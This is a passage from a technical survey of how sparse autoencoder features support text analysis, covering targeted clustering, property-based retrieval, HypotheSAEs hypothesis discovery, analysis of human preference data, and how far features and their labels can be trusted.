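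Spectral clustering treats the documents as a network in which similar documents have strong links. It divides the network into a chosen number of groups, cutting as little link strength as it can relative to the size of the groups. To name a group, Jiang and colleagues give a language model typical documents from the group and the features that are more frequent inside it than outside.

The first test used 960 news paragraphs that a language model had written to vary in topic, sentiment, writing style, and focus on the past, present or future. The SAE embeddings could separate the paragraphs by each of these properties. Ordinary dense embeddings mostly grouped them by topic, and so did Instructor-Large, a model designed to embed text according to an instruction about what matters.

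Real texts were harder to group. On two collections of tweets that people had labelled for sentiment and emotion, neither the SAE nor the dense embeddings produced groups that matched the labels, and Jiang and colleagues found no combination of phrases and number of features that worked. One likely reason is that every feature counts equally. If a dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, the clustering may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. Nick and Lily therefore describe SAE embeddings as an alternative lens rather than a better representation of text.

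### Styles of reasoning in mathematics solutions

GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Jiang and colleagues divided 1,000 of the solutions into three groups using each kind of embedding. For the SAE, they kept the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning", and they instructed Instructor-Large to represent that kind of reasoning.

To measure accuracy, they gave a language model only the descriptions of the three groups and asked it to assign each solution to one of them. A group's accuracy is the share of its solutions that the model assigned to it. Random guessing would give about 0.33.

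| Embedding | Group | Accuracy | Conductance z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Time, distance and speed | 0.417 | −16.0 |
| Dense | Costs and purchases | 0.938 | −45.9 |
| Dense | Counting objects | 0.981 | −22.4 |
| Instructor-Large | Time and duration | 0.515 | −15.0 |
| Instructor-Large | Financial problems | 0.978 | −40.1 |
| Instructor-Large | Counting objects | 0.879 | −21.6 |
| SAE | Procedures with words like "First" and "Then" | 0.753 | −2.36 |
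| SAE | Explanations with words like "so" and "since" | 0.548 | −4.22 |
| SAE | Direct solutions | 0.731 | −4.26 |

Only the SAE grouped the solutions by how they were written. Its groups were less distinct on average, with a mean accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.78 for the dense embeddings. Some of this difference is expected, because a solution can begin with "First" and later use "so", while few problems are about both shopping and speed. The lower accuracy is worth accepting for an analyst who wants to know about reasoning, because even a very accurate grouping by subject doesn't provide that information.

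The last column shows whether the groups are also visible in the dense embeddings. Conductance is low when a group's members are much more similar to one another than to the documents outside it. The z-score compares a group's conductance with that of random groups of the same size, so a strongly negative score means a compact group. The SAE's groups are only a little more compact than random ones, so clustering the dense embeddings would be unlikely to find them. But meaningless groups would also score close to zero, so the evidence that the SAE's groups are real has to come from their accuracy.

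"Style of reasoning" may also overstate what the SAE found. The descriptions of two groups depend on connecting words, and counting such words might produce similar groups. People wrote the solutions in GSM8K, so the groups might partly reflect different writers' habits.

A second example, with film summaries, is less encouraging. Jiang and colleagues asked for five groups based on how the characters are described. Instructor-Large again grouped the films mostly by genre, with a mean accuracy of 0.64. The SAE's groups had a mean accuracy of 0.40, and one of them, about people uniting for a common purpose, scored 0.17, below the 0.20 expected from guessing. Another was about examining an event, an organisation or a period, which has little to do with characters. When the researchers kept all the features, the SAE grouped the summaries by how they began, for example with "The story of" or the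 main character's name, which few analysts would think to ask for.

Without filtering, the SAE's groups in chat prompts, chat replies and texts from the Pile were about as accurate as the dense embeddings' groups, though accuracy varied more from group to group.

### The missing competitor

Jiang and colleagues didn't test an obvious alternative, which is to have a language model describe each solution's style of reasoning and then cluster the descriptions, as Clio does with users' requests. Both of their baselines embed the full solution.

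Other researchers have built similar tools for analysing reasoning traces. In *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025), a language model proposes criteria by which the traces differ, and a program clusters the criteria to remove near-duplicates. A language model then decides which side of each criterion a trace falls on. *FlowBalance* (2026) uses an even more similar method, in which a language model summarises the strategy in each solution and then groups the summaries in a second prompt. Neither paper appears to compare its method with SAE embeddings, and nobody else seems to have published such a comparison.

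Such a comparison would first have to define what counts as a style of reasoning. *FlowBalance* prompts the model to ignore differences in wording and to separate solutions that use different mathematical tools, such as coordinate and synthetic geometry. Under those instructions, the SAE's "First, then" solutions and its "so, since" solutions would often belong together. A written instruction lets the analyst define style explicitly, whereas with label filtering the definition depends on which features match the phrase. The SAE's advantage is that the analyst can switch to another axis by choosing other features, without having a language model reread every document.

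The dense baseline is also dated, since Instructor-Large is from 2023. *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) tests embeddings that depend on a stated aspect, by clustering Amazon reviews once by product category and once by rating. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) adapts existing embeddings to an instruction and tests them on aspects such as location, language and emotion. Either method could be a stronger baseline on GSM8K.

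SAEs can also group reasoning without filtering by label. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features on the average activation of each sentence in a model's reasoning. With so few features, each one acts as a category of sentence, which a language model names after reading examples. For one model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a human-written label. The researchers designed their scores to choose between SAE sizes and layers, so the scores don't show whether clustering dense embeddings of the sentences would have worked as well.

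### Searching for a property

In property-based retrieval, the user wants texts that have some quality, which the texts may never mention, rather than texts about a topic, as in an ordinary search. Jiang and colleagues give examples such as replies that express empathy, reasoning that checks an edge case, and stories that break the fourth wall. The analyst names the concept, as in the sceptics' tests, but has no labelled examples to train a probe on.

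The researchers built a benchmark from six datasets of 10,000 texts each and wrote 30 to 50 queries for each. A language model judged which texts met each query. The retrieval methods in the benchmark are shortcuts for analysts who can't afford to have a model read every text this way.

The SAE method first finds features whose labels resemble the query. A language model removes the irrelevant ones and ranks the rest, and each document's score is a weighted sum of its activations on those features. A temperature setting controls how evenly the weight is spread. Putting almost all of the weight on the top feature worked badly on every dataset, because single features tend to be narrower than the queries and feature labels are imprecise.

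Three of the six baselines used embedding models to compare the query directly with each text. In the other three, a language model first wrote up to 20 phrases that might occur in a matching text, and the system searched for those phrases. The strongest baseline used this second method with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

The main measure is mean average precision (MAP). For one query, average precision takes the position of each relevant text in the ranking, computes the share of texts down to that position that are relevant, and averages these shares. If the only three relevant texts are in positions 1, 3 and 6, the result is

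(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

A perfect ranking scores 1. MAP is the mean over all queries.

| Dataset | Expanded dense search | SAE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat replies | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |
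| **Average** | **0.416** | **0.438** | **0.492** |

The SAE's average lead over the best baseline is small and comes from three of the datasets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the SAE does best on data that resembles the chats it was trained on. The table only partly supports this, because the SAE scored below the best baseline on chat prompts and clearly above it on short stories. Its largest lead was on reasoning traces, perhaps because dense embeddings lose brief details in long texts, as Nick and Lily suspect.

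### What each method misses

Results varied greatly between queries, which the averages don't show. For user prompts that switch between languages, average precision rose from 0.235 with expanded dense search to 0.810 with the SAE. For prompts containing emojis, it rose from 0.066 to 0.480. Example phrases help little with such queries, because a text that switches languages can be about anything.

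The score fell from 0.719 to 0.110 for requests to write fiction and from 0.860 to 0.443 for requests for jokes. People tend to word such requests similarly, so a language model can guess useful phrases. The SAE's top feature for the fiction query was labeled as requests for creative writing in general, which may have led it to retrieve many poems and other texts that weren't stories.

Other failures came from features whose labels were close to the query but about something else. The query for brief replies led to a feature about instructions to be brief, and the query for stories with an AI or robot character led to a feature about AI as a technology. The SAE also scored only 0.063 on sexually explicit texts in the Pile, compared with 0.436. This may be partly because Goodfire removed many harmful features.

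One query was for replies in which the model repeats itself or seems stuck in a loop. The plain dense search returned a text about a model whose context memory was becoming corrupted. For the expanded search, a language model wrote examples of repetition, one of which repeated the sentence "The sky is blue." The top result was "Grass is green," which matched the example's topic but wasn't repetitive. The SAE had several features for repetitive output, and it returned a French text that repeated "de la peur" and a recipe that listed the same ingredients over and over. It scored 0.532 on this query, compared with 0.129 for the expanded search.

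Since the two methods fail on different queries, combining them helps. Jiang and colleagues merged the rankings with a standard formula that gives each document a score of

1 / (c + r₁) + 1 / (c + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are its positions in the two rankings and c is a constant, often 60. With that constant, a text in position 5 of one ranking and position 500 of the other scores 0.017. A text in position 100 of both scores 0.013. A strong result from one method therefore survives even if the other method misses it. The combination beat both methods on five datasets. On reasoning traces, where the dense search was much weaker, it did slightly worse than the SAE alone. Merging two different dense or keyword searches might also help, but the researchers don't report that test.

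A further experiment suggests that features and dense embeddings hold different information. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from a chat reply's dense embedding, whether each feature was active. The classifiers did well on some features, such as those for renewable energy and religious ceremonies, and badly on others, such as those for colours in code and command-line options. In a sample, the labels of the badly predicted features were about as accurate as those of the well predicted ones, so noisy features are unlikely to explain the difference.

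The choice of method matters less for an analyst who wants only a few good examples. On average, 73% of the top ten results from the expanded dense search were relevant before reordering, compared with 76% for the SAE. After a language model reordered the top 50 results, both figures rose to 86%, and combining the two methods gave 89%. It is therefore reasonable to start with a dense search and reordering, and to add the SAE when the property has no typical wording. The analyst could then train a linear probe on the results.

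### Features from text embeddings

SAEs can also improve searches when they are trained directly on dense embeddings. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on a medical corpus and tested them with three embedding models on six medical search datasets. On data like the training corpus, searching with the sparse features worked better than with the original embeddings. On other data, the sparse features lost less performance than the dense embeddings. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to reorder search results by fixing chosen features at a set value. This work, from outside Jiang and colleagues' group, makes it more plausible that sparse features are useful for search. But the medical tests measured ordinary relevance, so the evidence for an advantage on implicit properties still comes from a single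 benchmark.

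## When an outcome is recorded: finding what predicts it

Some datasets come with an outcome for every text, such as how many readers clicked on a headline, which party a speaker belonged to, or which of two replies a user preferred. An analyst can then look for readable properties that predict the outcome. Success is easier to measure here than in clustering, because the analyst can test whether a property predicts the outcome on new texts. The main SAE method for this task is HypotheSAEs, which produced the findings about headlines described earlier.

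### From features to hypotheses

As in the headline study, the analyst trains an SAE on the texts' dense embeddings, selects the most predictive features and has a language model label them. For the selection, Movva and colleagues use a regression with a penalty. If *y* holds the outcomes of N texts and *Z* holds their feature values, the regression finds the weights *β* that minimise

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

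The penalty works as in the SAE loss, but here it sets most feature weights to zero. A program adjusts λ until exactly 20 features have nonzero weights. If two features carry similar information, the regression tends to keep only one, so the list is more varied than the 20 best individual predictors would be. For headlines, the regression uses the difference in feature values between the two headlines in each pair.

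GPT-4o then writes three candidate labels for each selected feature, and a cheaper model applies each label to 200 texts. The researchers keep the label that best separates texts where the feature is strongly active from texts where it is weakly active.

The regression selects features, but the analyst ends up with labels, so a predictive feature is only useful if its label describes it well. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much can go wrong. Let S(Z) be the gap in the average outcome between texts on which the feature is active and all other texts, and S(Ẑ) the same gap for texts with the labelled property. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

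S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}

Precision is the share of the feature's texts that have the property, and recall is the share of texts with the property on which the feature is active. A very predictive feature with a very accurate label must therefore give a predictive hypothesis. At realistic accuracies, however, the bound is too loose to guarantee this, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. In the earlier invented example, the better protest feature had a gap of nearly 8 percentage points, a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. That makes δ about 63 points, so the bound rules nothing out, although the true gap was 10 points.

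### Selection and coincidence

With 4,096 features for the congressional speeches, some will correlate with party by chance, and the regression will tend to select them. Testing the selected features on the same speeches would show the same chance correlations.

This is why Movva and colleagues check the 20 labels on held-out texts, in a new regression that includes all 20 together. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one false positive even if every hypothesis were false. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 here, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less.

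Only 20 hypotheses are tested on the held-out texts, so the correction has to cover 20 tests rather than 4,096. An effect then has to be about 3.0 standard errors from zero to pass, compared with 2.0 for a single test. With 4,096 tests, it would have to be about 4.4, and many real but modest effects would fail.

The training and held-out data also must not overlap. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so the researchers made sure that no headline appeared in both sets. They also kept all excerpts from the same speech in one set.

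With an SAE trained on outside text, as in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, the hypotheses exist before the analysis begins. The researcher can then test them on the whole dataset, but has to correct for every feature in the dictionary.

### Tests against clustering and language models

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods:

- **BERTopic** clusters the same embeddings. The researchers then selected clusters with the same kind of regression and had a language model label them.
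- **NLParam** trains a small neural network to predict the outcome from the embeddings. A language model labels the units in the network's middle layer, and the method keeps a label only if it improves the predictions.
- **HypoGeniC** has a language model read examples with their outcomes and propose hypotheses, then propose more after reading examples that the current ones get wrong.

The first tests had known answers. In one, a Wikipedia article was labeled positive if it belonged to any of 5 common categories, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*, and each method had to recover the categories from the labeled articles. The other two used 15 Wikipedia categories and 5 topics of congressional bills. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. Here they measure how well the texts that fit a hypothesis match a true category.

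| Method | Wikipedia, 5 categories | Wikipedia, 15 categories | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The average lead over BERTopic is 0.06, but on the bills it is only 0.02, and BERTopic's labels there were closer in meaning to the true topics. Clustering should do well on this test because the answers are all topics. The two methods that rely more on a language model did much worse.

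The next table shows the results on real outcomes for the 20 hypotheses each method proposed per dataset. The first number in each cell is how many were significant on held-out texts, and the second is how well all 20 together predicted the outcome. The second number is R² for reviews, meaning the share of the variation in star ratings explained, and AUC for the other two datasets.

| Method | Headlines: clicks | Restaurant reviews: stars | Speeches: party | Total significant |
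|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15; 0.69 | 15; 0.76 | 15; 0.70 | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5; 0.66 | 11; 0.58 | 8; 0.65 | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 1; 0.62 | 12; 0.65 | 10; 0.64 | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3; 0.65 | 12; 0.78 | 5; 0.68 | 20 of 60 |

HypotheSAEs found nearly twice as many significant hypotheses as the next best method, and cost much less to run than NLParam and HypoGeniC, the two methods that rely on a language model. But the comparison somewhat favored HypotheSAEs. It used GPT-4o to write labels, while HypoGeniC used the weaker GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses. NLParam and HypoGeniC also trained on at most 20,000 examples to limit costs, while HypotheSAEs trained on 114,000 speech excerpts and 200,000 reviews.

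BERTopic was at a different disadvantage on the headlines, because both headlines in a pair describe the same article and will often fall into the same topic cluster. A shared cluster can't explain why one headline got more clicks. This probably accounts for much of the gap between 15 and 1. On the reviews, where the design doesn't disadvantage clustering, the gap is 15 to 12.

A count of significant hypotheses can also exaggerate how much an analyst has learned. For the reviews, HypotheSAEs lists three separate findings about staff: rude or aggressive staff, rude or unprofessional staff, and criticism of the staff's behaviour or attitude. With 10,000 held-out reviews, near-duplicates can each add enough predictive power to be statistically significant. HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better, but partly with hypotheses such as disappointment with the overall experience, which is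 almost a definition of a bad review. HypotheSAEs also found food poisoning and dishonest business practices, which a restaurant owner could act on.

Comparisons with earlier research on the same data are more encouraging. In 2016, Gentzkow and colleagues listed 300 phrases typical of one party's speeches. Movva and colleagues used HypotheSAEs to generate 100 hypotheses about the speeches, and 33 were significant. Of these, 28 remained significant after controlling for the phrases, and adding all 33 to the phrases raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.74. The hypotheses can also be easier to interpret. The list included "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, while HypotheSAEs found that Democrats criticise oil companies. On the headlines, all 15 significant hypotheses added predictive information to the five an earlier study had obtained from a language model.

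### What people reward in a model's replies

Developers train language models on people's choices between replies, often without knowing which traits people prefer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adapt HypotheSAEs to this problem. They embed both replies to a prompt, subtract one embedding from the other, and train an SAE on the differences. Each feature then represents a way two replies can differ, such as in their use of emojis. The SAE has only 32 features, with about four active on each pair.

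These features can be positive, meaning that reply A has more of the property, or negative, meaning that reply B does. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that an ordinary SAE can't represent both directions with one feature, so it tended to learn the same property twice, once for each reply.

After labelling the features, the researchers fit a regression for each feature *j*:

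Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

Here z_j is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length between the replies, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Including ℓ prevents a feature from looking important only because it is more common in long replies, which people often prefer. The researchers convert the result into a change in win rate, meaning how much more or less often a reply wins when it has the property.

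They applied the method to seven preference datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings probably don't show whether an answer is right. On the five main datasets, the 32 features together predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model, which is a language model fine-tuned to predict preferences, reached 0.766. Averaged over the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share ranged from 93% on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two models, to 30% on HH-RLHF, an older dataset of choices between helpful and harmless replies.

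The full embeddings averaged about 0.703, so about two thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model existed before the SAE. A better dictionary could close only the remaining third.

Refusals had the largest effect on LMArena, lowering a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who combines the two datasets may therefore be training a model on contradictory preferences.

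The researchers then tried to correct the LMArena data. They swapped the preferred and rejected replies in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the other questions, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change noticeably.

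### What the sparse step adds

These results show that the whole method works, but most of its performance might come from a good embedding, a regression and a capable labelling model. To isolate the SAE's contribution, Movva and colleagues replaced it with two simpler ways of getting 32 numbers from the same embedding differences. One takes the 32 embedding entries that vary most. The other uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They kept the labelling and scoring steps the same.

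A label's fidelity is the correlation between the feature's values and a language model's judgments of which reply has more of the labelled property. A label counts as reliable if its fidelity is statistically significant. The table shows averages over all seven datasets, and its last column excludes features that mean nearly the same thing as another feature.

| Source of the 32 features | Average fidelity | Reliable labels | Reliable and distinct |
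|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding entries | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| PCA | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The SAE gives an analyst about 70% more distinct, labelled properties than the raw entries do, and about four times as many as PCA does. This is the most direct evidence that sparsity helps, because little else differs between the rows.

Raw embedding entries aren't expected to have readable meanings, so it is surprising that 12.7 of them received reliable labels. The standard for reliability is rather low, though, because a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 test pairs and a correction for 32 features. Even at the SAE's average correlation of 0.33, a label typically accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in its feature.

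The ablation also measures how well a language model can label the features, not whether the labels lead to better discoveries. The researchers don't report how many of the raw entries' labels predicted preferences, or whether any described refusals. The ablation doesn't include clustering either, but the BERTopic comparison fills some of this gap because it used the same embeddings as HypotheSAEs and a similar selection step, with clusters in place of features. Together, the two experiments suggest that the SAE does help, and that it helps more when the outcome depends on something other than topic.

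A language model can easily check 32 properties, so the usual argument for an SAE, that it supplies far more candidates than a language model could check, does not apply here. A larger dictionary would offer more candidates. On Community Alignment, a dataset of choices among replies written to reflect different values, a dictionary of 128 features yielded 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 for the default size. But the larger dictionaries did not predict preferences better.

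### Which findings needed an SAE

Movva and colleagues compared their SAE method with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), which doesn't use an SAE. Instead, a language model reads individual preference pairs and proposes principles that explain the choices. The method then clusters the proposals and tests them with further annotations. Movva and colleagues took ten properties from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of the SAE's 50 properties predicted preferences, compared with 28 of the language model's. With both sets in one regression, 34 of the SAE's properties and 21 of the language model's did. The language model did better on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where all eight of its significant properties remained significant in the joint regression, compared with only four of the SAE's.

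On LMArena, the language model's principles included neither the dislike of refusals nor the preference for headings and lists. However, Movva and colleagues note that another method, which prompts language models and clusters their answers, also found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety. Researchers had already observed in 2024 that training on these votes makes models less safe. The SAE was therefore not the only way to find the problem, but it was useful for linking it to particular pairs.

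The relabelling needed the SAE even less. "The model refuses" is a known concept once somebody has thought of it. The researchers used a language model elsewhere in the study to find explicit refusals, but they did not test whether swapping the pairs it found would have worked as well. An analyst would also want to read the pairs before swapping them. One of the strongest examples is a request for a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, and developers may disagree about whether a model should refuse to write that.

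A better example of discovery comes from Community Alignment, where mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 points. The annotators seem to have disliked irrelevant mentions of the environment rather than the subject itself. Three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the mentions in the pairs were often beside the point. A user who asked what to wear to a formal event was told to rent something eco-friendly, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to consider its environmental impact. A model trained on these choices might learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant. *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed this pattern, and few analysts would have thought to test for it.

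Two checks against human judgment support the SAE's features. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and a language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active on the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three machine learning researchers who were not involved in the study also rated 47 predictive features. By their median ratings, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The researchers did not rate the rival method's properties, so their ratings don't show that the SAE's features were better.

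### When the outcome is a model's performance

The outcome can also be how well a model does on a text. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares language models at roughly the level of single words. It combines an embedding of each word in its context with the probabilities the models gave that word, then looks for groups of words that one model predicts better than another. The earlier finding about archaic spellings in OLMo 2 shows what such a comparison can reveal.

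In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) describe SAEfarer, a tool for studying a classifier's mistakes. They trained an SAE with 6,144 features on the activations of a model that sorts news articles into four topics. A user can rank the features by, for example, the share of science and technology articles mislabeled as business among the articles that activate each feature.

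Features can rank high in such a list by chance, especially if they are rare. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of articles and each of the 6,144 features is active on three random articles. About six features would then have an error rate of 100% and top the list. SAEfarer helps by showing how often each feature is active and letting users filter the list, but an analyst should still check a suspicious feature on new articles.

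In a pilot study, five doctoral students found the rankings helpful, though some doubted the quality of the SAE because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour. Some also found features with high error rates on articles that seemed ambiguous. The tool showed only short snippets, so they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong.

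## How far features and their labels can be trusted

Some of the students who tried SAEfarer doubted its SAE because they couldn't make sense of certain features. An analyst can doubt an SAE for four reasons: the dictionary may have no feature for a property, a feature's label may be wrong, a feature may be inactive on many texts that have the property it represents, and a second training run may produce different features. Testing hypotheses on the texts afterwards corrects only some of these faults.

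### Missing features

Jiang and colleagues repeated their main tests with a much smaller reader model, Gemma 2 2B, and two public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They again planted ten texts among 990 others. The larger SAE recovered some of the planted correlations, but with much more noise than the Llama SAE, and the smaller one recovered none. None of the smaller SAE's labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic", so an analyst could hardly have found the link between Croatian and emojis, however strong it was.

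A missing label doesn't prove the feature is missing, since *AxBench* often found a better feature for a concept under another label. Dictionary size isn't the only thing that matters either, since the larger Gemma dictionary has about as many features as Goodfire's but was also worse at recovering known film genres and tones. The two differ in the reader model's family, size and training, and in who wrote the labels, so the test can't show which of these matters most. In the retrieval benchmark, adding features helped more than using a larger Gemma model.

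The missing features are probably mostly rare ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. Each SAE had exactly the right dictionary size and sparsity. All four explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. A rare direction contributes so little to the average reconstruction error that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning it.

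Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive a similar pattern mathematically. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed atomic features, where atom *i* is present in a share p_i of the training texts. Under some further conditions, an SAE with *m* features and the right sparsity recovers every atom for which

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

Here C is a constant, and T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms except the *m* most common. A larger dictionary makes T(m) smaller, so the SAE recovers rarer atoms. The guarantee is weak, because if an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. The SAEs in the simulations recovered many more atoms than this.

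Whether an SAE has a feature for a property depends on how common the property is in the SAE's training data, not in the analyst's dataset. A property found in a third of the analyst's documents may have no feature if it rarely occurs in the chats or web pages the SAE was trained on. Training an SAE on the dataset itself, as HypotheSAEs does, avoids this mismatch.

Checking hypotheses afterwards can't uncover a pattern that the dictionary has no feature for, because there is no hypothesis about it to check. Clustering can also miss a rare pattern, which may not form a cluster. A language model has no fixed list of concepts, but it can still miss a pattern, as Gemini did with the Croatian texts in most batches. An analyst may get a different answer by giving the language model another sample, but a second run with the same dictionary will have the same gaps.

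### Wrong labels

To measure the quality of labels, Jiang and colleagues compared Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B with one for Llama 3.1 8B. As far as they know, the SAEs have the same design, size and training data, so the main difference is the reader model. They sampled 100 features that were active in more than 10% of the texts under study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which of 1,000 texts had each labelled property. They then calculated

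F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of texts activating the feature that have the labelled property, and recall is the share of texts with that property that activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active on 200 texts, all about dogs. If its label is "animals" and 500 texts mention animals, including those 200, precision is 1, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57. If the label is "poodles" and only 20 texts mention poodles, all among the 200, precision is 0.1, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.18. A label that is too broad or too narrow therefore lowers F1.

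In one version of the test, a language model wrote new labels from twenty texts in the dataset under study. With these labels, the 70B model's features had a clearly higher median F1 than the smaller model's on GPT-5's chat replies, but not on biology abstracts or texts from the Pile. Both SAEs were trained on chats, so a larger reader model seems to help mainly on text similar to the training data.

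In the other version, the researchers kept Goodfire's original labels, which came from chats. The 70B model's scores were similar on all three datasets, including the biology abstracts, which chat-based labels might be expected to fit badly. The 8B model's scores were also stable, though they varied more between features. This is reassuring for common features, but it is weaker evidence that the labels of rare features can be trusted. The researchers tested only features active in more than a tenth of the texts, whereas the planted correlations involved as few as one text in a thousand.

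Relabelling features can still be worth the effort. When the researchers relabelled the whole dictionary using chats and texts from the Pile, retrieval improved on datasets similar to those texts.

How much harm a wrong label does depends on when the analyst uses it. In dataset diffing, a language model relabels the features after they are selected, and when summarising them it is prompted to disregard any whose description doesn't fit the texts. In targeted clustering and retrieval, the labels are used to select the features, so a badly labelled feature may never enter the analysis. The search for correlations discards pairs of features whose labels have similar meanings, so the analyst loses a pair if a wrong label makes two unrelated features look alike.

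Checking a label afterwards can show that it doesn't describe a real difference, but it can't recover a real pattern that was given the wrong label. Clusters can be mislabeled in the same way, because somebody has to name each one, usually with a language model that reads only a sample of it. Written tests like LLooM's largely avoid this problem.

### Gaps within a feature

A feature with a sensible label can be inactive on many of the texts that the label describes. Feature absorption can cause this. Suppose the activation for a text about a dog is the sum of a "pet" direction and a "dog" direction. An SAE can represent this with two active features, or with one feature whose direction combines both. Both solutions reconstruct the activation equally well, but the second is sparser, so training may produce a dog feature that includes the pet direction, and a pet feature that is active on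 hamsters and rabbits but not on dogs.

Peng and colleagues found a real example in SAEs trained on Gemini's dense embeddings. For each of three dictionary sizes, the table shows what share of inputs with each two-letter beginning activated the feature that best represents an initial "a".

| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
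| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its general feature is mostly inactive on those inputs. The largest dictionary has both the specific features and a general one that works almost everywhere. This dip in the middle dictionary disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features per text as the largest one. Much of the problem may therefore come from making the features too sparse, at least for dense embeddings. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation on token-level activations.

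Absorption can reverse a comparison between datasets. Suppose datasets A and B each contain 1,000 documents. In A, 300 are about pets, including 250 about dogs. In B, 200 are about pets, including 50 about dogs. A pet feature that is inactive on dogs would be active on 50 documents in A and 150 in B, so pets would appear more common in B when they are actually more common in A. A judge who checks the documents would reject this hypothesis. The dog feature would correctly show that dogs are more common in A, but the analyst might never think to test whether pets are too.

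A feature can also combine unrelated concepts. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that was active on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. An analyst can usually notice this problem by reading the texts that activate the feature, but this doesn't reveal an absorbed concept, which is missing from those texts.

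Once a concept is on the list, checking each document for it mostly recovers the documents that its feature missed. A language model that applies the test "mentions a pet" should accept dogs as well as hamsters. Clustering has a similar fault if each document can belong to only one group, since a cluster about dogs takes documents away from a cluster about pets. A hierarchy like Clio's can bring the two clusters together under a broader heading.

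### Different dictionaries from the same data

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose showed that SAEs trained on the same data can learn substantially different features when only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, changes. Two analysts who follow the same procedure may therefore start with different lists of candidate features.

Larger dictionaries keep many of the features found in smaller ones. Peng and colleagues compared an SAE of 4,096 features with five larger ones, up to 131,072 features. About 70% of the smallest SAE's feature directions had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

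These tests varied the dictionary's size and training data, not the seed, so they don't contradict Paulo and Belrose. Common features were more likely to have matches. This suggests different SAEs may share a core of common features and differ more in their rare ones, which would be bad for an analyst looking for rare patterns.

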